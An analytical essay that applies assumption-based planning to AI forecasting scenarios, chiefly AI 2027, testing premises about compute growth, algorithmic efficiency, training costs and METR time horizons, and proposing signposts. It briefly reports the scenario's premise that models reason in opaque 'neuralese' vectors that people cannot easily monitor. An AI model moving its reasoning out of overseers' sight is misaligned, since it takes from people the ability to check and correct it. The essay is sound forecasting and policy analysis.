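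Authors who seem to agree may still differ, though, so asking each one separately is useful. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, co-wrote the timelines supplement. Schwarz reports in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that the median year for superhuman coding was 2033 for FutureSearch's forecasters, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their first footnote that the story shows something like their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A consensus list drawn up in one meeting might have left out both the differences between the forecasters and the gap between the story's date and its writers' medians.

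The last technique is to look for failures that the text never discusses, as the Army analysts did with the long-range weapons. AI 2027 discusses the possible failure of one premise very well. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written words and begin passing their internal vectors, long lists of numbers, back to themselves. This "neuralese" makes the models more capable and much harder for people to monitor. AI 2027 explains why nobody had yet done this in a leading model, suggests other developments that would have a similar effect, and concedes that the story would be importantly different and more optimistic if AI still reasoned mostly in honest English.

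AI 2027 treats another premise quite differently. OpenBrain's largest cluster is spread over campuses across the country, and according to a footnote, fibre cables let them work almost as if they were next door to each other. The footnote mentions the risk of eavesdropping but not what would happen if distant campuses couldn't train one model efficiently. Dean thinks OpenAI's data centres were probably too poorly connected in 2024 for a training run on much more than about 100,000 chips, so something has to change for the story's cluster to work in late 2025.

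Comparing documents also turns up mistakes. One footnote gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 100 million H100s in September 2027 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that Dean uses as his unit). Dean projects that figure for the whole world at the end of 2027, and about 12 million for the leading company in the third quarter. The footnote's figure is probably a slip, but it affects the footnote's estimate of how efficiently OpenBrain's AI learns.

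### Twelve premises of AI 2027

In the table, "explicit" means the writers state the premise somewhere in the story, footnotes or supplements. One row comes from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next by improving software alone.

| Kind | Premise | Where it comes from | Stated value | Explicit or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
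| Paradigm | Language models trained further by reinforcement learning keep improving until they automate AI research | Story, January to June 2027; Lifland and Jurkovic | Time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, perhaps faster later | The trend is explicit, the absence of a ceiling implicit |
| Paradigm | Reasoning in neuralese becomes worth its cost | Story, box on neuralese | By April 2027 | Explicit, with fallbacks |
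| Paradigm | Models learn to judge work that has no checkable answer, and so can learn from their own best attempts at it | Story, box on iterated distillation and amplification | Early 2027 | Explicit |
| Paradigm | Software research alone can turn a superhuman AI researcher into superintelligence | AI 2027, takeoff supplement | 19 + 95 years of human research, which AI does in about four months | Explicit |
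| Compute | The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly | Dean, section on production | 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 | Explicit |
| Compute | The leading company gets a growing share of that stock | Dean, section on distribution | From about 5% to 15–20% | Explicit |
| Compute | Distant campuses can train one model together | Footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland | 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 | Explicit, without a fallback |
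| Compute | Nothing seriously disrupts the supply of chips | Chart caption by Lifland and Jurkovic | None | Explicit |
| Compute | The leading company has its own inference chip in 2027 | Dean, section on research automation | Each chip equals 100 H100s and costs $600,000 | Explicit |
| Cost | Revenue grows fast enough to pay for the compute | Dean, section on industry metrics | Revenue of $140 billion and compute costs of $100 billion in 2027 | Explicit |
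| Cost | Existing capabilities keep getting cheaper for customers | Footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 50 times a year | Explicit |
| Cost | Building or matching a leading system stays too expensive for all but a few companies and states | Storyline up to September 2027 | None; American rivals are 3–9 months behind | Implicit |

A supplement can give an explicit figure that has little evidence behind it. Dean labels each section's status, calling those on production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and the one on how the leading company uses its compute a best guess. The estimate that OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers comes from the best-guess section. Dean warns that such figures depend on the rapid progress in the story, so they can't serve as independent evidence that the progress will happen. Even the production forecast depends slightly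 on the story, since AI-assisted chip design raises the average efficiency of new chips in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

The implicit half of the first premise can be seen in the options that Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model allows. Growth in the time horizon may be steady, speed up or slow down. In the slowing version, which they give a 10 percent chance, each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last. Even then the time horizon rises without limit, and no version has it level off below what a superhuman coder needs.

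The scenario never states the last premise in the table, so it has to be inferred from several plot details. In early 2026 several public models catch up with one of OpenBrain's older ones, and one of them has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. From then until September 2027, no newcomer or open model affects the plot. The serious competitors are other large American companies and a Chinese state-backed collective. The collective steals one of OpenBrain's models but still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. Russian spies also steal algorithmic secrets, but these help little because Russia has no notable AGI project. American officials draw up a plan to hand rivals' data centres to OpenBrain, which would make little sense if a leading system were cheap to build.

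The writers do account for falling costs, stating that the price of a given capability drops about 50-fold a year, so a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 next year. But this is what customers pay for capabilities that already exist, and the race in the story is about the newest ones. The writers leave unstated the premise that cheap AI arrives too late to change who is in the race. Implicit premises like this one are worth finding because nobody checks them until they are written down. Once they are, readers can test them as they can test Dean's growth rates against new data.

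Three of the twelve premises are suitable examples for the remaining steps. The paradigm premise is that language models trained further by reinforcement learning will keep improving until they automate AI research. The compute premise is that the world's stock of AI chips will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year until the end of 2027. The cost premise is that only a few companies and states will be able to afford to build or match a leading system. The compute premise is the easiest to test because it has a number and a date.

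Stating a premise as a number also makes it easy for others to replace. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's work but assumes that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Changing that one premise shows readers exactly where the two differ.

### A list that came before the stories

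Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), who didn't use ABP, chose their premises first, then built their advanced AI scenarios from them and published the reasons for each choice. They picked 25 initial parameters for their potential to change important decisions about AI, though the published tables list only 22. They then kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible, and dropped those they considered too far "upstream" or "downstream" of the rest.

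They treated each of the nine parameters as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by examining parameters in pairs and triplets, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types of scenario.

The researchers dropped most of the technical premises when they cut the list to nine. Two of those dropped were whether developers can get past the "data wall", a shortage of good training text, by increasing the supply at least fivefold, and whether production still limits the number of AI chips. The researchers reasoned that both matter mainly because they affect whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold, a premise they kept. The closest thing to a cost premise among the nine is whether anyone publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup>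 arithmetic operations.

This makes sense for writing a varied set of stories, because two parameters that move together add little variety. But it removes much of what planners need for the next steps of ABP. An official could follow chip production and the supply of data for years before AI sped up research, but one who knows only that AI may or may not do so has nothing to watch until it happens.

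The rules for discarding combinations also contain assumptions. CFG ruled out a full-scale race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI has already greatly accelerated AI research, because it thought states would otherwise be unlikely to make AI enough of a security priority. Every scenario in the set depends on that judgement. CFG also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, which it found plausible but less relevant to policy. Readers couldn't tell from the finished stories alone that CFG excluded the first future because it seemed unrealistic and the second because it was less useful.

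### When does the list end?

The definition of an assumption is so broad that the list could go on indefinitely. AI 2027 also depends on the laws of physics and on people continuing to want software. Dewar and colleagues accept that obvious facts qualify, and their only guidance on length is that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many. They advise including too much rather than too little, and leaving step 2 to remove whatever can't fail within the planning horizon. If planners have to cut earlier, they should keep only the assumptions whose failure would force a larger change. They should also involve the organisation's leaders, because every cut takes away options the leaders might have wanted.

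The complaint that analysts find what they already suspect is harder to answer. Someone who knows about chips will find compute premises, and anyone who reads AI 2027 in late 2026 can draw on eighteen months of published criticism. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption. They rely on repeating the process, keeping important assumptions on the list for the next planning cycle so that it becomes more complete over time. They also think that missing an assumption in a given cycle matters less than neglecting the most important ones already found.

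That works for an army, which plans again every few years, but not for a team that disbands after publishing a scenario. The AI 2027 team has kept going, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judges that reality is moving at about 70–90 percent of the pace the team predicted. But grading predictions doesn't by itself add any assumptions to the list.

The other safeguard is to bring in people who disagree. Dewar and colleagues want the list to give critics and sceptics inside an organisation a way to make their case. They recall that the Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and that only the political skill of some officers kept it alive. *AI 2027* encouraged people to dispute its scenario and announced prizes for the best alternatives. One outside response, the Second Thoughts blog post *When Decades Become Days*, sets out what it calls the "active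 ingredients" of the forecast, the key assumptions behind its dramatic result. Outsiders who follow the same debates may still share the writers' blind spots, so a chip engineer or a banker who finances data centres could be more useful than another AI forecaster.

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice, and a similar method gives a quick estimate of how many premises are missing. Two people independently list the premises in the same text. If one finds 12 premises, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both people tend to notice the same things, so it helps to choose two who think differently.

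## Which premises carry the most weight, and which could fail?

In step 2, the analyst negates each premise to see whether it is load-bearing, then asks whether a plausible event could make it false within the period the scenario covers.

### Negating the premises of AI 2027

If language models stop improving before they can automate AI research, there is no superhuman coder in March 2027, and almost none of the scenario's later events happen. If instead many companies can afford a leading system, superhuman AI still arrives, but the race is no longer confined to a few companies and states. Both premises are load-bearing, the paradigm premise more so. The plot would hardly change if the price of existing capabilities fell 10-fold a year instead of 50-fold.

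The compute premise is harder to negate because it is a number. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 2.24 a year instead of 2.25, the premise would be false, but nothing in the story would change. It is more useful to ask how far growth can fall before the story changes. At 1.5 times a year, the stock takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, because 1.5<sup>2</sup> = 2.25. Dean's figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 implies about 20 million in December 2025. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year from then on, the stock would reach 100 million in December 2029.

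The premises' order of importance can depend on the decision a reader has to make. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a rule that requires monitoring of training runs above a compute threshold. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower the threshold, and eventually small, unmonitored clusters will be enough. If a single consumer chip were enough, the rule would probably be unworkable. For an official in charge of such a rule, the cost premise matters at least as much as the paradigm premise.

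### What could break them in time

Dewar and colleagues accept any method of finding plausible changes, including historical analogies, games and gut feeling. They think people outside the organisation are almost better at this than insiders, whereas finding the assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the plan.

Which events could break a premise depends on the scenario's horizon. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the non-profit institute Epoch AI, companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. Most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2027 were therefore probably under construction by late 2026, and a gradual loss of investor enthusiasm would come too late to break AI 2027's compute premise. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan could still break it. If the horizon were 2031, a gradual loss of investor enthusiasm could break it too.

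The paradigm premise could fail if reinforcement learning runs out of tasks that software can grade, or if another method overtakes it. A change of method can also make progress faster than expected. On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Someone who extrapolated the trend just before the change would have underestimated later progress, so an analyst should ask what could make progress either slower or faster than a premise assumes.

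If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance times the probability that it fails within the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives the paradigm premise an importance of 10 and a 20 percent chance of failing by 2031, and the cost premise an importance of 6 and a 40 percent chance. The cost premise ranks first, with 2.4 against 2.0. If the paradigm premise had a 25 percent chance of failing, it would rank first instead, with 2.5. Nobody can reliably tell 20 percent from 25 percent on such a question, so analysts can use the ranking to identify negligible premises but not to decide which of two serious ones comes first.

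Dewar and colleagues prefer not to cut the list at this point, because planners might well have deleted the disappearance of the threat in Europe. Later, if replanning for every failure would take too much work, planners can compare the resources needed to prepare each response with the risk it addresses. They can start with the responses that need the fewest resources relative to the risk and leave the rest for the next planning cycle.

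### A worked example with effective compute

The effect of a failed premise is easiest to see in a formula. Developers can get a more capable model by using more training compute or by using it more efficiently. Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less compute a given capability needs each year. They call this algorithmic efficiency, although better training data also contributes to it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

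If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in ln 1,000 / (ln *c* + ln *a*) years. The table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| Compute slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.6 |
| Efficiency slows | 5× | 2× | 3.0 |
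| Both slow | 1.5× | 2× | 6.3 |

If both premises fail, the delay is 3.7 years, which is longer than the sum of the two separate delays, about two and a half years. Slower efficiency growth alone causes a delay of only about five months, because compute provides most of the gain while it grows 5-fold a year. Once compute growth has fallen to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency provides most of the gain, so the same slowdown in efficiency adds 1.7 years.

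The 5× figure for compute is close to current estimates. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate and calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute.

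The growth of the largest training runs may not continue, even without a crisis. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest training runs grow twice as fast as the supply of chips, the share of chips they need roughly doubles every year, unless the runs also get longer. A share of 5 percent would become 80 percent in four years.

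Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes a similar point about companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total has grown because other organisations hold most of the chips. Within a few years they may have a much larger share, and then their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could hardly speed up without dramatic economic changes. The premise that training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year is therefore vulnerable on any horizon much beyond 2027. AI 2027's premise is safer because it concerns the world's stock of chips and needs only 2.25-fold growth a year.

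Efficiency is much harder to measure. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem by fitting the results of 179 models on 38 tests to a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* determines how much capability additional compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They then measured how fast *b* rose among the leading models.

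Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, but the range is 1× to 50×, mostly because *k* is uncertain. The estimate is 4× with *k* from Meta's Llama 2 models and 20× with *k* from Llama 3.1. They don't know why the two differ so much.

Other estimates are just as far apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), puts it at about 3.5×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. His guess also covers post-training, which most earlier estimates largely miss.

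| Efficiency growth per year | Whose central estimate | Years to a 1,000-fold gain if compute grows 5× | Years if compute grows 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The slowdown in compute causes a delay of 4.6 years on the lowest estimate of efficiency and less than ten months on the highest. An analyst therefore can't say how much a scenario depends on the compute premise without taking a view on efficiency, which is the number researchers know least about.

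### Which cost does the cost premise mean?

Newspapers report both that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive. Both are right because the reports refer to different costs. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

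In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find a much smaller fall in price, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used on a whole test. This matters because newer models write out long chains of reasoning, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer. They also started in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep early fall, and had far more models per test than the study they compare their results with. The rate varies within their data. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

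Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available system on a task, by contrast, rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. On the science test, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. This cost matters for scenarios with huge numbers of AI workers.

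The cost premise in AI 2027 depends mainly on what it costs to train a model that matches an earlier leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×. Together, these improvements reduce the cost of a given capability to about a quarter each year. A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $250 million next year and $62 million the year after.

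According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training a leading model is rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, training a leading model two years from now would cost about $12 billion. Fewer organisations could then afford to compete to build the best model, although many more could afford to match today's best.

The shorter lags matter more for AI 2027, where OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it. If costs fall fourfold a year, a company nine months behind a $1 billion model still has to pay about $350 million to match it. That keeps most companies out, so the premise holds, though not by a wide margin.

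The premise looks much weaker on a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an existing level of capability with less compute than any before, and finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, with the same improvement in chips, the follower would pay about $38 million after nine months and about $160,000 after two years. At those prices, newcomers should have appeared in the scenario well before September 2027.

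MIRI's figures don't belong in the table on effective compute, however. Followers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation, and the usual accounts leave out the compute used for the larger model. This may partly explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. Distillation helps a follower match what a leader has already done but doesn't help the leader go further. All of these sums also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model afterwards, so $38 million would be a lower bound on what a newcomer needs.

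### When one event breaks several premises

The twelve premises from AI 2027 can fail in 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 combinations. ABP's rule of considering one failure at a time reduces these to twelve worlds. The rule has an exception for premises whose joint failure has effects that their separate failures do not, and technical premises often meet this condition.

Compute and efficiency are linked, for one thing. Whitfill and colleagues model the length of task that AI can complete as a function of effective compute, and they assume that algorithms improve according to how much compute researchers have for experiments. As ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If companies divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth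 rate of everything else. (The rate here is logarithmic, so half of 5× a year is about 2.2×, not 2.5×.)

In the worked example, compute growth drops from 5× to 1.5× a year, which cuts its logarithmic rate to about a quarter. In their model, the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth falls by the same proportion, so efficiency growth drops from 3× to about 1.3× a year. The 1,000-fold gain then takes about 10 years, compared with 4.6 in the table, which slowed only compute growth.

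Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. They tested one implication of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the length of tasks the AI could complete rose with training compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude. They don't regard this as decisive, partly because the gains seemed to level off a little at the highest levels of compute.

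A second possible link is that some algorithmic improvements bring most of their benefit in large training runs, as experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest. According to Epoch AI's account, replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer that language models use now cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. This change accounts for 72 percent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, part of what researchers measure as better algorithms is an effect of larger runs, and that part would shrink if runs stopped growing. But the experiments were tiny, and the result for real models is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude.

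The main argument against a tight link is that researchers, human or artificial, might find improvements that need little compute. AI 2027 assumes they will, since in its scenario software research alone produces superintelligence in a few months. Whitfill and colleagues assume this can't happen. Anson Ho leans towards thinking that compute is a serious bottleneck, but doesn't think it rules out a rapid software takeoff. An analyst who is unsure can treat the link as a premise and test the scenario with and without it.

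Premises also fail together when they share a cause. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments and cut back reinforcement learning, which would endanger both the compute and paradigm premises. A chip shortage would do much the same. But the two events would probably have opposite effects on the cost premise. After a financial collapse, used chips and idle data centres would be cheap, so newcomers could catch up with leaders who had stopped advancing. In a shortage, chips would be expensive, and the companies that already had them would be hard to catch. A planner who considered only slower compute growth, and not its cause, would miss this difference.

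Shared causes also make premises much more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent. Suppose two premises each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. If a financial collapse would break both premises and has a 15 percent chance of happening, the chance that both fail is at least 15 percent.

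A planner can deal with this without writing 4,095 worlds. Dewar and colleagues mention the cross-impact matrix, a table for judging how each event or failure affects each of the others. Twelve premises make 66 pairs, which a small group could discuss in a day. The planner could then keep the single-failure worlds and add one world for each shared cause, such as the collapse and the shortage.

### Searching the combinations by computer

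When a scenario's assumptions are expressed as numbers, a computer can test far more combinations of them than a workshop can. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, analysts simulate a plan thousands of times with different values for the uncertain assumptions and record when it fails to meet its goals. A statistical program then searches the results for a short description of the conditions under which the plan fails. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures rather than best in the most likely one.

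The formula for effective compute shows how a plan can survive the failure of either of two premises but not both. Suppose a plan depends on a 1,000-fold gain within four years. It succeeds if annual compute growth times annual efficiency growth is at least 5.6. If only compute growth drops, from 5× to 2.5×, the gain takes 3.4 years and the plan still works. If only efficiency growth drops, from 3× to 2×, it takes 3.0 years. If both drop, it takes 4.3 years and the plan fails. An analyst who tested each drop separately would have called both premises safe, even though the assumed compute growth of 2.5× is no lower than the current growth in chip sales.

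RAND has used robust decision making to look for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would reduce greenhouse gas emissions under many assumptions. Robust decision making is closely related to ABP, and some of the same people have worked on both. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo, Dewar and colleagues, applied ABP to counterterrorism.

A simple model takes little computing to run. Trying five values for each of twelve premises would take 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, runs, but analysts can sample a few thousand of them. Building the model is the hard part, because somebody has to write down and defend how each premise affects the others. As a start, Whitfill and colleagues have published a web application that turns any path of compute into a forecast of the tasks AI can complete. However, it has their link between compute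 and efficiency built in, so it can't show what happens if that link is wrong.

A model also leaves out whatever its makers couldn't express in numbers. Growth in chips is easy to include, but it is much harder to include whether a government would seize a data centre or whether a new method would replace language models. For a scenario like AI 2027, planners could reasonably use a computer to search the compute, efficiency and cost premises and discuss the rest in a workshop. RAND's eight futures give no quantities for compute, efficiency or cost, so somebody would have to supply them before running a model.

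## What would show that a premise is failing?

Planners who know that a premise could fail still need to notice in time if it does. In step 3, they decide in advance which observations would show that the premise is starting to fail, then watch for them while the plan goes ahead.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine. They think ambiguity is usually the harder problem, as the Army's workshop found when it discussed the United Nations. If no single event settles the matter, planners count each event as evidence for or against the assumption and judge how much evidence would be enough. A signpost therefore usually makes an assumption look more or less vulnerable without refuting it. One disappointing language model doesn't refute the paradigm premise, but three in a row from different companies should worry anyone who relies on it.

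Someone who gains by misleading the observer may fake a signpost. Dewar and colleagues mention an enemy who sends false messages, a bank robber with an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to play it down to regulators, so their announcements make poor signposts unless outsiders can check them.

An assumption usually needs several signposts because it can fail in several ways. One signpost can also be relevant to several assumptions. For example, signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have affected American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO. Some signposts are worth watching only after another has appeared.

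Someone also has to watch for signs that a premise is failing, and the planners may not be the right people to do it. The Army's doctrine depended on what foreign weapons could do, and intelligence agencies were better placed than the doctrine writers to track that.

### Shell's list of names

Dewar and colleagues' clearest example of a signpost that worked is Shell's decision about the Troll gas field. They take it from a book by Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario planning in the 1980s. The platform depended on high gas prices, which had lasted nearly ten years but could drop sharply if relations between the Soviet Union and NATO improved and the Europeans lifted their limit on Soviet gas.

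Shell's planners therefore asked what would have to happen in Moscow first. They thought Soviet leaders would need a justification for loosening political control, like the New Economic Policy that Lenin introduced during massive unrest over food. Their "Greening of Russia" scenario described a Soviet Union that restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They identified politicians who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and economists who might support it, including Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

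This was a good signpost because it was public and nobody had a reason to stage it for Shell to see. It was also specific, since the planners had identified both men beforehand. It came early too, because the limit on Soviet gas still had not fallen when Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993, though they expected it to.

Shell started hedging before the signpost appeared. It found the scenario plausible enough to try to make the platform cheaper, avoid overinvesting in new oil fields, and refuse to buy other oil companies at the high prices its competitors were paying. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It had also begun designing a system for trading oil as a commodity, which normally takes years, and had it running by the time prices collapsed.

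The story comes from a participant who knew how it ended, and Dewar and colleagues note that he gives no details of how Shell responded once the Soviet reforms were under way. The oil price collapsed in 1986 mainly because OPEC's members were producing too much, a danger Shell had also considered, so the hedges helped largely for a reason unrelated to the list of names. The account also leaves out any signposts that appeared without the expected change following.

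### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a premise is failing. A signpost appears in 70 percent of cases where such a premise is failing and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. Out of 100 such premises, 20 are failing, and the signpost appears for 14 of them. It also appears for 8 of the 80 sound ones. So when the signpost appears, the probability that the premise is failing rises from 20 percent to 14 in 22, or about 64 percent. That is enough to justify some preparation, but a planner who gave up the plan every time the signpost appeared would be wrong more than a third of the time. If the signpost doesn't appear, the probability drops to about 8 percent.

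A second, independent signpost with the same error rates raises the probability to about 92 percent if it also appears. A signpost drawn from the same data as the first adds little. If it appears in 95 percent of the cases where the first was right and in 90 percent of those where the first was wrong, the probability rises only from 64 to 65 percent.

Planners can easily count the same evidence twice in AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that converts scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR's time horizon. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours applied the rule to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Because this estimate is calculated from the index, a jump in both is only one piece of evidence.

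Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If a planner checks the signpost every quarter for two years, and each check has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 57 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to less than 7 percent, but delays the warning by three months and misses some real failures.

The error rates here are invented, and too few AI premises have failed for anyone to measure real ones. Planners can roughly estimate a proposed signpost's error rates by applying it to past data and counting how often it would have been wrong.

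### Signposts for three premises

The table gives one signpost for each of the three premises from AI 2027. These signposts illustrate step 3, and no agency is known to use them.

| | Paradigm premise | Compute premise | Cost premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scenario assumes | Language models trained further by reinforcement learning improve until they automate AI research | The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027 | Only a few companies and states can afford to build or match a leading system |
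| Measure | The best public model's time horizon at 80% success | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | A newcomer's training cost as a share of the cost of the leading model it matches |
| Threshold | Less than 2.5-fold growth in a year | Less than 11% growth on the previous quarter, twice in a row | Below 10%, for two newcomers |
| Time window | Any 12 months up to the end of 2027 | Every quarter up to the end of 2027 | Within nine months of the leading model's release |
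| Data source | METR's tests | Chipmakers' accounts and Epoch AI's estimates | Technical reports and outside tests of the newcomers' models |
| Who watches | A government AI institute | A trade or energy ministry | The agency that controls chip exports |
| Expected lead time | Up to a year, for plans that need automated research by 2028 | About six months | A few months at most |
| What would count against an alarm | Steady gains on open-ended work that experts grade | Buyers are waiting for a new chip and orders are rising | The newcomers trained on the leader's output or left out major costs |

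The threshold for the paradigm premise, 2.5-fold growth in the horizon over a year, allows for measurement error. It corresponds to a doubling every nine months, while the AI 2027 team expected a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold growth in a year. The horizon could also grow this slowly because companies have less compute, so planners should also check chip sales. If sales are still rising quickly while the horizon stalls, the paradigm is the more likely cause.

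For the compute premise, quarterly chip sales give an earlier warning than the stock of chips. While the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, each quarter's sales add about 22 percent to it. If sales then stopped growing, the signpost would appear after two quarters, but the stock would keep growing at more than a 1.5-fold annual rate for four quarters.

The 10 percent threshold for the cost premise lies between the two earlier estimates of what a newcomer nine months behind would pay. The estimates are about 35 percent of the leader's cost if training costs fall fourfold a year, and about 4 percent if they fall at MIRI's fastest rate.

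This signpost is the easiest of the three to fake, because a newcomer gains prestige by appearing to spend little, and a company that uses smuggled chips has strong reasons to hide them. It also comes late, since the newcomers already exist by the time anyone can test their models.

### METR's time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks as the models and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. This length measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it.

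Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and 17-fold at the newer one. A planner who had based a threshold on the older rate would have missed a severe slowdown from the newer one.

By May, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit were already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

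Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if a model has to succeed 80 or 95 percent of the time. That is one reason to use the 80 percent horizon for the paradigm signpost. According to Naam, this horizon reached four hours with Mythos Preview in early 2026. It had been 15 minutes in March 2025, so it grew roughly 16-fold in a year, and the signpost was not close to appearing.

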